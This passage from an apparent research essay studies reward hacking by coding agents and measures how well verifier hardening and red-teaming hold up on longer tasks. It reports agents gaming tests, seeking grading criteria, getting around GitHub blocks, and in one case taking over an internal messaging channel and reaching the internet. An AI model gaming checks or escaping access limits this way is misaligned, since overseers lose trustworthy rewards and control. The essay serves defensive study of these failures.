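Rajan's later results are much better. For 324 wrong fixes that had passed the tests in a public training set, the pipeline produced 290 new tests that accepted the reference solution and rejected the wrong fix. The method works when the system can check the result by running code. But this success rate doesn't measure how secure the tasks became, because a test that blocks one wrong fix may still accept another.

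Comparing an agent's work with a reference solution may also become less informative as tasks get more open-ended. In one training set, where the task was to undo a small planted bug, 41% of the submitted fixes differed from the reference only in behaviour that the bug report didn't mention. In another, based on real changes that programmers could make in many ways, the figure was 59%. Many of those differences may be harmless, but someone has to decide which ones are. An agent that builds a whole product has far more freedom to differ from the reference.

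### When designers close one route

According to the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument, agents will move to another exploit when designers block the first. Rogero collects several cases from 2026 in which agents tried to do this. When the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents looked for other commands to get around the block. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a coding benchmark, and tried various elaborate ways to obtain the grading criteria.

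Rogero describes a pattern of escalation, from looking for leaked answers, to searching for copies on other sites, to attacking outside systems. The steps come from different models at different companies, so they don't show one agent going through all of them. But the events before the Hugging Face breach come close to showing that. For more than two months, OpenAI's agents had used an internal system to pass messages, and they eventually gained control of it. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days the agents found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

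These agents had been trained while their exploits still worked, which probably strengthened the habit. Incidents like this show that agents can switch to another exploit, but not how often they do.

Thaman's hardening test gives some idea of the frequency. It applied four defences to the same multi-step tasks, first one at a time and then together:

| Defence | What changes | Runs with an exploit |
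|---|---|---|
| None | The agent works next to the grading scripts and leftover task data | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names vary, or a code unique to the run must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader checks intermediate work | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs outside the agent's environment and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
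| All four | | 0.8% |

With all four defences, agents completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference small enough to be chance.

Each of the four defences, used alone, lowered the exploit rate by between 20% and 42%. The rate would not have fallen if agents had always found another exploit, so many must have gone back to honest work. OpenAI's o3 did so when it lost access to the precomputed log results. Some agents may still have switched to other exploits. If the defences had blocked their shares of exploits independently, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit with all four in place. The measured rate was a little lower, which would happen if some agents gave up only once every route was closed, but the gap could also be noise.

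The newest model in this test was Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may be more persistent. Agents also completed more than four-fifths of the tasks, so they could usually find an honest solution. Displacement is more likely on very long projects, where an agent that can't do the work has less reason to return to it. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep changing their evaluations as models improve.

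*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after studying four ways of rewarding coding agents: tests, rubrics, user feedback and a second agent that checks long tasks. Well-targeted verifiers suppressed reward hacking in its experiments, but the paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents become more capable, and that verification must evolve with them. This conclusion is drawn from experience rather than proved, and it concerns agents' capability, not the length of their tasks. It also leaves open the possibility that designers can keep up if they continue to update their verifiers.

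Rajan's audit shows how quickly a fixed verifier can become easier to exploit as models change. With the same prompt and the same 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8%. Task length can't explain the increase, since the tasks were the same. Some of these differences may be harmless, but the rate still rose from 8.2% to 21.8% when counting only differences in behaviour that the bug report described. Both models saw part of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

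### How the effort grows

Human review, such as checking environments against the BenchJack checklist, takes more time as the number of environments grows. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took about 33 minutes per original task. At that pace, 10,000 similar tasks would need roughly 5,500 hours, or about three people working for a year. A large developer can afford that, but this standard of review left 23 of 100 sampled tasks hackable. Reviewing a 100-hour project would presumably take longer than reviewing a bug fix.

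Automated red-teaming scales with computing power instead. Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on 100 KernelBench tasks in about a day, and Rajan spent $2.51 checking 400 rewarded runs from a training set. Developers can also reuse a fix wherever tasks share a verifier. But adding computing power brings diminishing returns, as Böhme and Falk found with fuzzers, and agents in training are getting more of it too.

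Longer tasks also make it harder for these loops to check their repairs. After each repair, an agent must solve the task honestly to confirm that it is still possible. A single run on *SWE-Marathon* can cost hundreds of dollars, so this check could easily cost more than the attack. The solver may also fail because the project is too hard. If it succeeds 30% of the time, a check that allows one attempt will reject 70% of good repairs. Zhong and colleagues dropped any Terminal-Bench task that their solver couldn't complete in four attempts, and the same rule would exclude many very long projects.

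Designers could instead test repairs with a stored reference solution, as the team did on KernelBench. This takes few resources, but the reference uses only one of the possible methods. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and the check missed the error because the reference didn't load code that way.

Automated searches also share the blind spots of the model that runs them. For example, an agent could work out the trick of slowing down KernelBench's reference program from the way the benchmark defines speed, without seeing the verifier's code. Yet no agent found it in 49 attempts on that task without the code, while agents that could read the code found it twice.

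Repeating a search uncovers a few more hackable tasks. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of Rajan's 49 tasks, for a combined total of 35 different tasks. Each run missed about a fifth of that total. All three runs used the same model and prompt, so they can't show what a different searcher would find.

In Rajan's work on scientific tasks, a red-team agent spent up to an hour on each task and failed to hack any of the 61 it finished. Rajan also corrupted correct answers in known ways and gave them to the graders, without using a language model. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong answers. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the required locations were missing. The red-team agent had finished the tasks for four of these five graders without finding a way to hack them.

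People also have blind spots, since hackable tasks remained in SWE-bench Pro after they had spent 404 hours on it. Combining people, several models and mechanical tests should help, as long as they don't all miss the same things.

### Measuring whether designers keep pace

A low rate of successful hacks isn't enough to show that designers are keeping pace, because it says nothing about how many rewards agents earn honestly. Suppose an agent solves a share h of its attempts honestly and passes a share b through exploits that designers missed. The unearned share of its rewards is

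b / (h + b).

Longer tasks demand more of designers even if they contain no extra exploits, because the agent solves fewer of them honestly. If exploits succeed in 1% of attempts and the agent solves 30% honestly, about 3% of its rewards are unearned. If it honestly solves only 3% of longer tasks, the same 1% exploit rate makes a quarter of its rewards unearned. Designers would have to cut successful exploits tenfold, to 0.1% of attempts, to bring the unearned share back to about 3%.

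On this measure, designers keep pace if the unearned share doesn't rise as tasks get longer and agents get stronger. But it should count against them if they hold the share down only by rejecting honest solutions or by spending a growing part of their budget on security.

A second number would show whether the workload is growing. Let k be the average number of separate repairs an environment needs before a fixed search stops finding exploits. If a developer builds E environments a month and can make R repairs, its backlog grows by

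E × k − R

repairs a month. With 100 new environments that need three repairs each, a team that can make 300 repairs a month stays level. If longer tasks need six each, it must double its capacity or build half as many.

The counting argument matters to designers only if k rises steeply with task length. If k doubles when task length doubles, security takes the same amount of work per hour of task, and a budget that grows with the cost of building tasks can cover it. If k doubles with every few added steps, no realistic budget can cover the work. *SWE-Marathon* had 12 patches for 20 projects, or 0.6 per project, which is hard to reconcile with such rapid growth. But that figure leaves out the defences its designers built in from the start and any exploits they missed.

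Attack-and-repair loops already generate the data needed to estimate k, because they record every accepted patch. Researchers could run such a loop on projects of one, ten and 100 expert hours, spending the same share of the construction budget on security each time. A stronger model from another developer would then attack the hardened projects, and the researchers would confirm its hacks by running code wherever possible. The researchers could also plant a few flaws beforehand without telling the hardening team. If the team found nine out of ten of these flaws in the short projects but only half in the long ones, a fall in reported exploits would be weak evidence that the long projects were secure.
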